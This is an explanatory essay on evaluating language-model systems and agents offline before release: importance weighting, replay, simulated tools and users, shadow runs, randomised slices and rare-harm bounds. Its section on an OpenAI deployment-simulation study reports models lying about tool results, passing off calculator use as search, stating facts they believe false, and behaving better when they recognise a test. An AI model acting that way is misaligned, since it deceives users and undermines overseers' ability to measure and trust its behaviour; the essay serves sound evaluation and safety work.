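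Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually pick each one at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The weight of a reply is therefore the product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the length of the text. For the choice between A and B, the mean squared weight was 6.44. If the mean squared ratio were only 1.05 per token, the mean squared weight of a 200-token reply would be about 17,000, and 1,000 logged replies would have an effective sample size of 0.06.

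The probabilities can also be hard to get, because many companies sell access to a model without revealing them. Even when they are available, they can be wrong. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The incumbent was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. One candidate was the same model with the same instructions, so every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of answers. The researchers suspect that the causes were inconsistent splitting of text into tokens and random variation in the service that ran the model. For three candidates that did differ from the incumbent, the effective sample size was below 1%.

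Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of models correctly only 38% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from chance. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47%. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but doesn't add any answers that resemble the candidate model's.

Poor coverage, which Landesberg and Narayan blame, seems to be a small part of the problem. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers looked typical of a given candidate, depending on which of the three it was. But in their formula for the lowest achievable standard error, poor coverage accounts for a factor of about 1.3 to 2, while the total penalty they report is a factor of 24 to 61. Most of the penalty must come from very uneven weights among the answers that do look typical.

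A much simpler method got 94% of the pairs right. The researchers had each candidate answer the prompts afresh, and a cheap language model scored the answers after they had calibrated it against a stronger one. (The stronger model's scores also served as the truth, so this says little about how users would have reacted.)

### What a replay can observe

Running a new model on stored inputs is called a replay. It shows exactly what the candidate would write, but not how the user would respond. As in a shadow run, the user wrote the next message in the log in response to the incumbent's reply, so if the candidate asks a customer which phone they have, it gets no answer.

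Logs are harder to reuse for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a database, because a new model may use the tools differently from the old one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay of technical investigations, in which a new model receives the tool results recorded for the old one and software checks whether it reaches the same conclusions. This is cheap and can't damage anything, but if the new model would have run a different database query, the log has no result for it. The share of matching conclusions also measures only how often the models agree. The alternative is to run the tools again, but the live systems may have changed since, and an unreleased agent could delete files or leak data during the test.

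### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), which tests a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers sample messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, the grader, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecasts were right.

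Grading the new model's replies avoids the missing-outcome problem, because the grader needs only the conversation and the reply. For example, a grader can see that the model refused to answer even if no customer reads the reply. A forecast based on these grades can still be wrong if the new model ends up in different conversations in real use, or behaves differently there than in the test.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool.

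The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three successive releases gave 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

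Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where it found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

Before a release, a developer can't know which rates will change a lot, and would have to go by the size of the predicted change. The simulation also does well when judged this way. According to the published rates, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and got the direction right in ten of those 12.

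Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

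Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The simulation was more accurate than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). The average depends mainly on common misbehaviours, because the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation's failure in predicting false facts roughly cancelled its great success in predicting lies about tools.

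Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, since a forecast of no change is bound to be poor for categories chosen because they changed.

The simulation did better than rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. They had registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates. The p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts.

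The typical forecast was reasonably close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across all the releases were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

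Another advantage of replay is that it is harder for language models to recognize as a test. Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary test cases.

Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations per model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

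### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With perfect simulation, that should give the real rate apart from chance, so it lets them split the error in two:

forecast / actual = (simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

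The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from the older model, which the researchers call off-policy prefixes. The second measures how far the test environment differs from the real service, and the two can partly cancel each other out.

With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The imperfect environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error of the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search, for example, depends on when the model runs it.

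The conversations mattered less, probably because successive GPT-5 models serve similar users in similar ways. A model with a major new ability could attract different requests. Even under a single model, the typical week-to-week variation in misbehaviour was larger than the typical change between adjacent models, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

Replaying a single reply also leaves out its consequences. A user might rephrase a refused request until the model gives in, or a model might build on its own earlier mistake. In the simulation, the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the results don't show how the new model's own replies would change the conversation. Emotional reliance, which can build up over many messages, was three times as common as forecast. This is consistent with an effect of the model's own earlier replies, although the test environment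 could also be responsible. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

### Simulating the tools, the users or the whole environment

To replay agents safely, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tool results. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code.

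They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real use.

This is encouraging, but a believable tool result can still be wrong. The original conversation becomes less useful as the new agent's calls differ more from the old one's. The employees' tasks were also limited to those for which OpenAI had the complete code, which it would lack for many users' tasks.

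Simulating the users makes it possible to test whole conversations. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, did this at Nubank, a digital bank that serves customers in Brazil. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and manner, and responds to the agent. The simulator also generates the tool results and keeps them consistent, so that a card's status doesn't change for no reason. For four versions of an agent that had already been live, the simulated failure rates closely tracked the real ones.

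The bank then used the simulator to choose which new versions to try on customers. In one live A/B test, a new agent developed this way raised the share of customers who didn't need a human by 4.9 percentage points and a satisfaction score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) by 36.7 points. Later the bank screened 29 model configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, and the chosen one raised the share who didn't need a human by another 8.8 points.

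These results are good for the agents but are weaker evidence for the simulator. The correlation is based on only four versions, and the A/B tests included only agents that had passed the screening, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. The simulated tools don't connect to the bank's systems, so a simulation can show that the agent asks for a new card but not that the card gets sent.

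Researchers can also train a simulator on the log instead of asking a general language model to imagine the environment. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train one to predict a compressed numerical form of what an agent will see after each action. The agent and the simulator take turns until the task ends, and another part of the model predicts the rewards. This is a version of the direct method, so it needs no weights. In the paper's four test environments, which include a simulated shop and a text-based household game, the ratios between the two agents' probabilities for a whole task spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

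The simulator's rankings of agents had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised weighting, the best conventional method. But most of the rankings contained only five versions of one agent, which acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Telling these apart is much easier than choosing between two competent agents. With so few versions, the intervals around the correlations are also very wide, in one case from −0.91 to 1.00.

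The method also steers the simulated environment towards observations that make the tested agent's later actions more probable. A real website doesn't change to suit the agent reading it, so this could bias the estimated values. When the researchers removed the steering, the rankings got worse, so the steering may compensate for some other weakness of the simulator. The researchers tested only how well the method ranks agents, not how close its estimated values are to the true ones. They acknowledge that errors can build up from step to step.

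### Weighting a few coarse decisions

Weighting can still work if the action is defined more simply than as the full text of a reply. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach based on a language model. They treated each reply as a choice of tool (none, web search, running code or email) and style (concise or detailed). This gives eight possible actions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The same language model still writes the text, so the method can compare rules for when to use a tool, but not one language model with another.

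Seven students used the coach and rated 280 replies. The log didn't record propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the conversation and facts about the user. They capped the weights at 50, which very few reached. A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one.

That ranking depends on how the rewards were combined. The total gives tool success more weight for users who know more about health. Never using a tool scored higher on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, and slightly higher on satisfaction. The two intervals for the total also overlap.

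Always using a tool appeared to harm users with low health knowledge but high self-confidence. An average could plausibly hide harm like this, but the study split only seven students into four groups, so each group had about two people. The estimates also treat each turn separately, so they don't include a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

### Matching answers by meaning

Another way to make text comparable is to treat similar answers as nearly the same action. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with human-rated answers from an old model and unrated answers from a new one. Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The method then weights the old answers so that, as a group, they are as close as possible to the new ones. This technique is called optimal transport because it minimises the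 total distance needed to move one group onto the other.

The weights replace the probability ratios in a doubly robust estimate:

V̂ = average judge score for the new answers + Σ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

The sum is over the old answers, and the weights add up to 1. If an automatic judge scores a certain kind of answer too highly, and the new model writes many answers of that kind, the old answers that resemble them get more weight and lower the estimate.

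For this to work, the old answers must cover the range of the new ones, and the judge's error must change gradually with meaning. The second condition may not hold for some tasks. "Hold the button for two seconds" and "hold the button for ten seconds" are nearly the same text, but only one may restart the phone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues object to using standard meaning-based representations in a simulator for a similar reason, which is that two observations can differ by a single "not" and lead to entirely different results.

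Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a set of rated answers. They estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to its opponents'. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, the average error was 4.9 percentage points with one way of combining several small judges and 2.9 with another. The ordinary doubly robust method, with estimated weights, was off by 8.8 and 13.0 points.

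Matching meanings may not explain this. When the researchers replaced the meaning-based numbers with simple word counts, the error fell in three of the four Chatbot Arena settings and rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points in the fourth. Their theory also suggests the method can need a lot of data. If the answers vary in ten independent ways, halving one part of the error bound takes about 1,000 times as many rated answers. So far the method covers only single answers, not conversations.

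### Combining a biased log with a small experiment

All these methods can give wrong estimates if users choose which model they talk to. Someone who likes short texts may pick a model known for brevity and then rate it highly, so the model's logged ratings are higher than they would be if everyone used it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines such a log with a replay and a small experiment that assigns models at random.

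The replay shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how people rate such texts when they haven't chosen the model. The value of model a in situation x is then

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces in the replay

where r(x, m) is the average rating of output m in the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to identify the value. The log isn't needed for that, however large it is, but it can reduce the noise in the estimate of r.

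The proof assumes that the replay reproduces what the live model would write, that the experiment covers those outputs, and that a user's hidden preferences affect the rating but not the text. This last condition fails in a conversation, because impatient users write different follow-up messages. Two replies are rarely identical, so in practice covering the outputs means using a model to generalise from similar replies.

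In a test with news summaries, the researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended model was than the best one for each article. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental ratings, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 when it was pooled with the log. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128 for pooling. In a second test with software repairs, the best way to use the log depended on how much weight the reward gave to whether the repair worked. The summaries and repairs were real, but the researchers created both the biased log and the experiment by resampling them.

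The theorem applies only to models that took part in the experiment. If a candidate has run only in shadow mode, the help desk would first have to let it answer some customers. The method can make a small live test more informative but can't replace it. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised evaluation.

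## When does the evidence justify giving a system live control?

Promotion means letting the candidate carry out its own actions. The decision depends on how much better the candidate probably is, what a mistake would cost, and whether anyone could undo it. If L is a lower bound on the candidate's gain, V(π) − V(π₀), the help desk could promote the candidate when

L > m and n × c ≤ C

Here m is the smallest gain that would make the change worthwhile, and n is the number of customers who would get the candidate's replies before the desk could notice and undo a mistake. The largest loss per customer that the desk considers possible is c, and the largest total loss it can accept is C.

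With the doubly robust method and a paired comparison, a typical log of 1,000 cases gives L ≈ 0.013. The candidate passes if any improvement is worthwhile (m = 0), but not if the desk requires a gain of two percentage points (m = 0.02). If the candidate is much cheaper to run, m can be negative.

Suppose 1,000 customers write each day, and the desk needs a week to find out whether a reply worked. If the candidate took over completely, it would answer about 7,000 customers before the first results arrived. If it were 20 percentage points worse than the incumbent, 1,400 more problems would go unsolved, compared with 70 if it had answered only 5% of customers. Switching back to the old software takes a minute and limits the damage at a help desk, but it doesn't help a patient who has already had an overdose.

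The confidence level should also depend on the harm from promoting a worse system and the benefit from promoting a better one. If the harm would be 19 times the benefit, promotion does more good than harm on average only when the probability that the candidate is worse is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A 95% confidence bound doesn't give that probability. To estimate it, the desk needs to know the results of similar past changes.

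### Checks to make first

A lower bound means little if its assumptions fail, so the desk should check them before it compares L with m.

| Check | What to look at | At the help desk | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Actions the candidate would take and the incumbent never does | Passes, since the incumbent sends B 10% of the time | Try those actions in a small live test |
| Effective sample size | The weights, calculated from both systems' probabilities | 155 out of 1,000 | Collect more data or randomise more |
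| Confounding | Who chose the action, and what they knew | Passes, since software chose at random | Run a sensitivity analysis, then a trial |
| Stable environment | Results by week, planned changes, limits on capacity | Unknown | Use recent data and promote in stages |
| Reward | Whether the worst outcomes lower the score | Unknown | Measure those outcomes separately |

The effective sample size needed depends on the decision. Here, an effective sample size of 155 gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is useful for detecting a gain of seven points but not a gain of one.

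The log can't settle the last two checks, which are whether the technicians could handle 800 calls instead of 100 and whether some customers whose problems count as solved have given up.

### Deployment, screening or a trial

Thomas and colleagues, who developed the cut-off bound, think a high enough bound can justify deployment. A live test also has an error rate, and it exposes users to a system that may be worse. When a company's own software randomised the logged actions, the company can verify the support and the propensities. But their main evidence comes from simulators, which weakens their case.

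Most industrial teams use offline estimates only to choose what to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes evaluation as a funnel, in which offline estimates remove most candidates and a few go on to a live experiment. Live experiments can take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects, so companies can't run one for every idea. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same sequence for a job-search service.

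*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains how Facebook used its Horizon platform to decide which notifications to send. The live system records each decision to send or drop a notification, the probability of that decision, and several measures of what the user does. Facebook then uses six estimators, including weighted and doubly robust ones, to estimate a new policy's value from the log and choose which policies to test online. A policy that passes starts on a fraction of the traffic. It keeps making some choices at random, and Facebook retrains it daily on the results.

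In Horizon's A/B tests, a new policy starts out about level with the old one and improves as it learns from its own decisions, so the offline estimate for the first version is a poor guide to the eventual gain. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) make a similar point from their work at the Brazilian bank Itaú in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. An estimate for a fixed policy can help compare candidates, but it can't guarantee how they will rank once they keep learning from live results.

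For medicine, Joshi and colleagues recommend silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for prospective studies, especially randomised trials, which measure what happens to patients. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive. They recommend adaptive trials for checking a system continually after deployment, but warn that these may not keep up with improvements in AI, so hospitals may also need safe forms of small-scale randomisation. When randomisation isn't possible, they would accept careful observational studies that allow for unmeasured confounding.

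Much of this disagreement comes from differences between applications. An advertiser with a randomised log loses some clicks from a bad decision and can undo it the same day. A hospital usually has to estimate propensities from incomplete records and can't reverse the outcomes, so the same lower bound should count for much less.

### Shipping from offline tests alone

Teams that build products on language models often test a change offline by having another model grade the product's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Schultzberg points out in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* that these tests take hours, while A/B tests often take days or weeks. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026) works out when a team could skip the A/B test.

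The method starts with past changes that went through both tests. Each has an offline effect, which is the change in the graded score, and an online effect, which is the change in what users did. If the offline effects predicted the online effects well, the team can use a new change's offline result to estimate the chance that it would fail to help users. The rule is:

- Ship the change if that chance is at most α.
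- Stop the change if the chance that it would help is at most α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the two effects follow a joint normal distribution. In the paper's main example, a company changes a customer-support agent. An offline gain of x percentage points predicts an online gain of about 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) points, with a standard deviation of 0.216. With α at 10%, this gives:

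| Offline gain (points) | Predicted online gain (points) | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Stop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact thresholds are 2.94 and −3.02 points. The team would ship 14% of changes, stop 6% and test the other 80%.

Noise can make a good offline test look much worse than it is. In the example, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true online effects, but the company has only noisy estimates of both. Real differences between changes account for 80% of the variation in the measured offline effects and 50% in the measured online effects. The measured offline effects would therefore explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24% of the variation in the measured online effects. The team can correct this by subtracting the known noise variance from each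 measured variance before calculating the share.

The correction can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a media site that ran thousands of A/B tests on its headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online outcome was the click rate. Even after the correction, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale for the change to ship without a live test, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

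This shows that the rule can prevent action on weak evidence. It doesn't show that offline tests are weak in general, because a headline's clarity is not the same as its ability to attract clicks.

Offline predictions can be much more accurate when they use the outcome that matters. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions. In *ACT*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the results to predict how a new ranking formula would affect measures such as likes. For each pair, they count the outcome of the video that the formula would rank higher. Over 100 past A/B tests, their predictions for one measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the real changes, explaining 67% of the variation. The correlation doesn't show how often they predicted the wrong direction.

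The biggest assumption in Schultzberg's rule is that the next change resembles the past ones. In one simulation, offline results explained 72% of the variation for one kind of change and 2% for another. The two kinds might be, for example, small prompt edits and replacements of the whole model. A team that pooled them would see 27%. If it then applied the pooled rule with α at 5% to the second kind, 10.6% of the changes it shipped would fail to help. The error rate can be even higher when the mixture is hidden. When one change in five came from a group for which offline results were less predictive, the error rate among shipped changes was 26% instead of the permitted 10%.

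The grader can also favour one version's style. In the support example, if the grader recognises good answers from the new system three percentage points less often than good answers from the old one, a true gain of 2 points would appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To find the bias, the team needs people to label answers from both versions.

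### Auditing the changes that skip the live test

Once a team uses such a rule, it no longer measures the online effects of changes it ships or rejects without an A/B test. If developers learn to raise the offline score in ways that don't help users, the remaining tests may look normal because the changes with the highest scores ship untested.

Schultzberg proposes audits, which are A/B tests on a random share of the changes the team would otherwise ship untested. The choice has to be random, because a team that audits only the changes it has doubts about learns little about the rest. The audit can run while most users already have the new version, so it doesn't delay the release.

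In a simulation, offline gains above two points suddenly began to predict worse online results. Without audits, about 31% of shipped changes failed to help, three times the permitted rate. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the shift in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of shipped changes, it detected the shift in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 review periods, and harmful releases after the shift fell from 59 to 23 per run.

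An audit rate of 40% uses up much of the saving. In the support example, the company would still test 80% of changes normally and audit about another 5%, so it would avoid only about one A/B test in seven. A lower rate saves more tests but takes longer to reveal a problem.

The team might also run live tests of some changes it would otherwise reject on the offline evidence. Without these tests, it can't find out whether it is rejecting good ideas. They are harder to justify when a change could hurt somebody, since the offline evidence already suggests that the change is bad.

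### Giving the candidate a randomised slice

A randomised slice is a small random share of live cases in which the candidate's actions take effect. It provides outcomes that a shadow run can't, including the outcomes of actions the incumbent never takes. It also lets the candidate deal with the consequences of its own earlier actions, as long as the desk assigns whole conversations rather than single messages.

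To choose the size, the desk can start from the smallest gain it wants to detect. With the true values of 0.61 and 0.68, a 5% error rate and the normal approximation, it would have a 90% chance of showing an improvement with these numbers of customers:

| Candidate's share | Customers in total | Customers the candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,500 | 385 |
| 5% | 8,000 | 400 |
| 10% | 4,300 | 430 |
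| 50% | 1,600 | 800 |

A smaller slice makes the test take longer, and below about 10% it hardly reduces the number of people the candidate has to answer. But it gives the desk more time to notice a serious problem. If the desk has 1,000 customers a day and results arrive after a week, the candidate would answer 70 people before the first results with a 1% slice and 3,500 with a 50% slice.

The doubly robust comparison needs about 2,100 logged cases for the same 90% chance, compared with 8,000 for a 5% slice, because the incumbent already sends B to 10% of customers, while the candidate in a 5% slice would send it to 4%. A slice is most useful when the incumbent never tries the candidate's actions, when the propensities are doubtful, or when earlier actions affect later situations.

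A small slice can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale, such as the queue for technicians. To find them, the desk could switch between the systems from day to day. Some systems have to be tested in turns because control can't be split, as with a building's cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a test in which a learning system called BCOOLER and an existing controller took turns running the cooling of two building complexes. The researchers ignored the two hours after each switch and compared periods with similar temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It also handed control back to the existing controller whenever it found no action it predicted to be safe.

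The desk should set its stopping rules before the slice begins. It can promote the candidate to the next stage when the lower bound on the gain exceeds m, and withdraw it when the upper bound falls below m. It also needs a maximum length, because a very small difference could take years to settle. If it checks the results repeatedly, the bounds have to be valid at every sample size. One severe harm may be reason enough to pause, whatever the average is.

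A staged rollout might give the candidate 1% of customers, then 5%, 20% and 50%. Each stage has to last long enough for delayed outcomes to arrive. After promotion, the desk could let the old system keep answering 5% of customers so it can still compare the two. If the candidate is seven points better, this would mean about 3.5 fewer problems solved per 1,000 customers.

### Randomising the incumbent for later evaluation

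A company can also make future off-policy estimates better by choosing how its live system randomises. Douglas and colleagues derive the best probabilities for IPS under different assumptions. If the company knows neither which candidate it will evaluate nor how well the actions work, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst possible error. If it knows the candidate but not the success rates, the best choice in the worst case is to act as the candidate would. If it knows both, and rewards are 0 or 1, it should take each action with probability proportional to

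π(a | x) × √μ(x, a)

where μ is the action's success rate. At the help desk this means sending A to 19% of customers and B to 81%. The variance would then be 0.3% lower than if the desk simply ran the candidate.

Douglas and colleagues conclude that a company should use such a log instead of testing the candidate live. But a system that sends B to 81% of customers carries almost the same risk as the candidate, which sends it to 80%. Although the formula improves a live experiment, the company still has to expose people to the new actions.

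A more realistic option is to slightly raise the share of customers who get B. If the incumbent sent B to only 1% of customers, the IPS estimate from 1,000 cases would have a standard error of 0.21. At 5% it would be 0.09, at 10% 0.064, and at 20% 0.043. The first few percentage points reduce the error the most. If B worked only 30% of the time, each additional percentage point would mean about three fewer solved problems per 1,000 customers.

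To prepare for several candidates, Douglas and colleagues replace π in the formula with the square root of the average squared probability across them. If the desk thinks it is equally likely to evaluate our candidate or one that always sends A, it should send A to about 54% of customers.

With thousands of actions, the company can favour promising ones while leaving the others some chance of being chosen. In a simulation with 100,000 items and 1,000 logged cases, the candidate recommended 200 items. Choosing uniformly among the 181 items with the highest predicted reward produced the log that gave the most accurate estimate. A method that gave every item a probability proportional to a power of its predicted reward had about 28% more squared error. That increase seems acceptable because the log can also be used to evaluate future candidates that recommend different items.

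Randomizing some choices can improve training as well as evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that YouTube trained a recommender with data from 5% of traffic, in which the choices were partly random. Watch time rose by 0.07% compared with training on the same amount of non-random data.

When actions change later situations, randomising each action may not be enough. In a simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a shop chooses among six discount policies, and frequent discounts teach customers to expect them. The best policy offers no discounts, but customers in a log of random discounts had nearly always come to expect some. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the six policies no better than chance, with an average rank correlation of −0.04. With a log of the same size from seven different past policies, the correlation was 0.70. To evaluate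 long conversations, the help desk should therefore let several policies each handle whole conversations.

### Rare harms

An average can hide a rare but severe harm. Suppose reply B causes one in 10,000 customers who receive it to lose all their data, and the desk considers each loss as bad as 1,000 unsolved problems. The candidate sends B to an extra 70% of customers, so it adds harm equal to 0.7 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.07 unsolved problems per customer, which cancels its whole seven-point advantage. But a log with 100 B replies has a 99% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the desk would see only the gain.

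Rare harms therefore need their own limit. The earlier calculation for rule violations in a shadow run also applies here. After n independent live cases without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the desk needs about 30,000 such cases. In a 5% slice, this would take 600,000 customers, or 600 days at 1,000 customers a day. If one harm occurs, the desk needs about 47,000 cases.

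The desk also has to detect the harms. If customers report only half of them, it needs 60,000 cases without a report. And 30,000 easy cases provide little reassurance if the harm occurs only during a power cut or with one old model of phone.

The formula can help set the pace of a rollout. After n cases without harm, the highest harm rate not yet ruled out would produce an average of 3m/n harms in the next m cases. To keep this number at one or below, the next stage can be at most a third as large as all the earlier ones together. Growing from a total of 1,000 cases to 30,000 would then take 12 more stages.

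For a harm such as a death, even one expected case is far too many, so the desk can't wait for harms to happen and learn from them. It has to prevent them, for example by requiring a person's approval or blocking dangerous actions in software. A shadow run helps test these barriers because it shows which proposals they would have blocked, without anyone carrying the proposals out.

### Medical and driving guidance

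Good Machine Learning Practice, a set of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls for data that represent the intended patients, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after deployment, according to Joshi and colleagues. A silent trial can help meet the first two because it uses a hospital's current patients and live data. It can measure a diagnostic model's accuracy under those conditions, but not whether patients do better when doctors use the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should apply the FDA's principles to patients' outcomes as well as to the device's performance.

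Medical researchers have reporting guidelines for AI, such as DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI. According to Joshi and colleagues, these require researchers to describe their design and evaluation in terms of the intended clinical use. The guidelines set minimum standards for papers, not for the evidence a hospital needs before it gives a system control.

The supervised-driving figures that Tesla gave European regulators go further than shadow-mode evidence because they reflect the consequences of the software's steering and braking. But the collision rate is for the software and the driver together. A driver who takes over just before a crash prevents a collision that an unsupervised car would have had.

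Removing the driver is therefore a second promotion and needs its own evidence. To rule out a rate above one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million unsupervised miles without a fatal crash.
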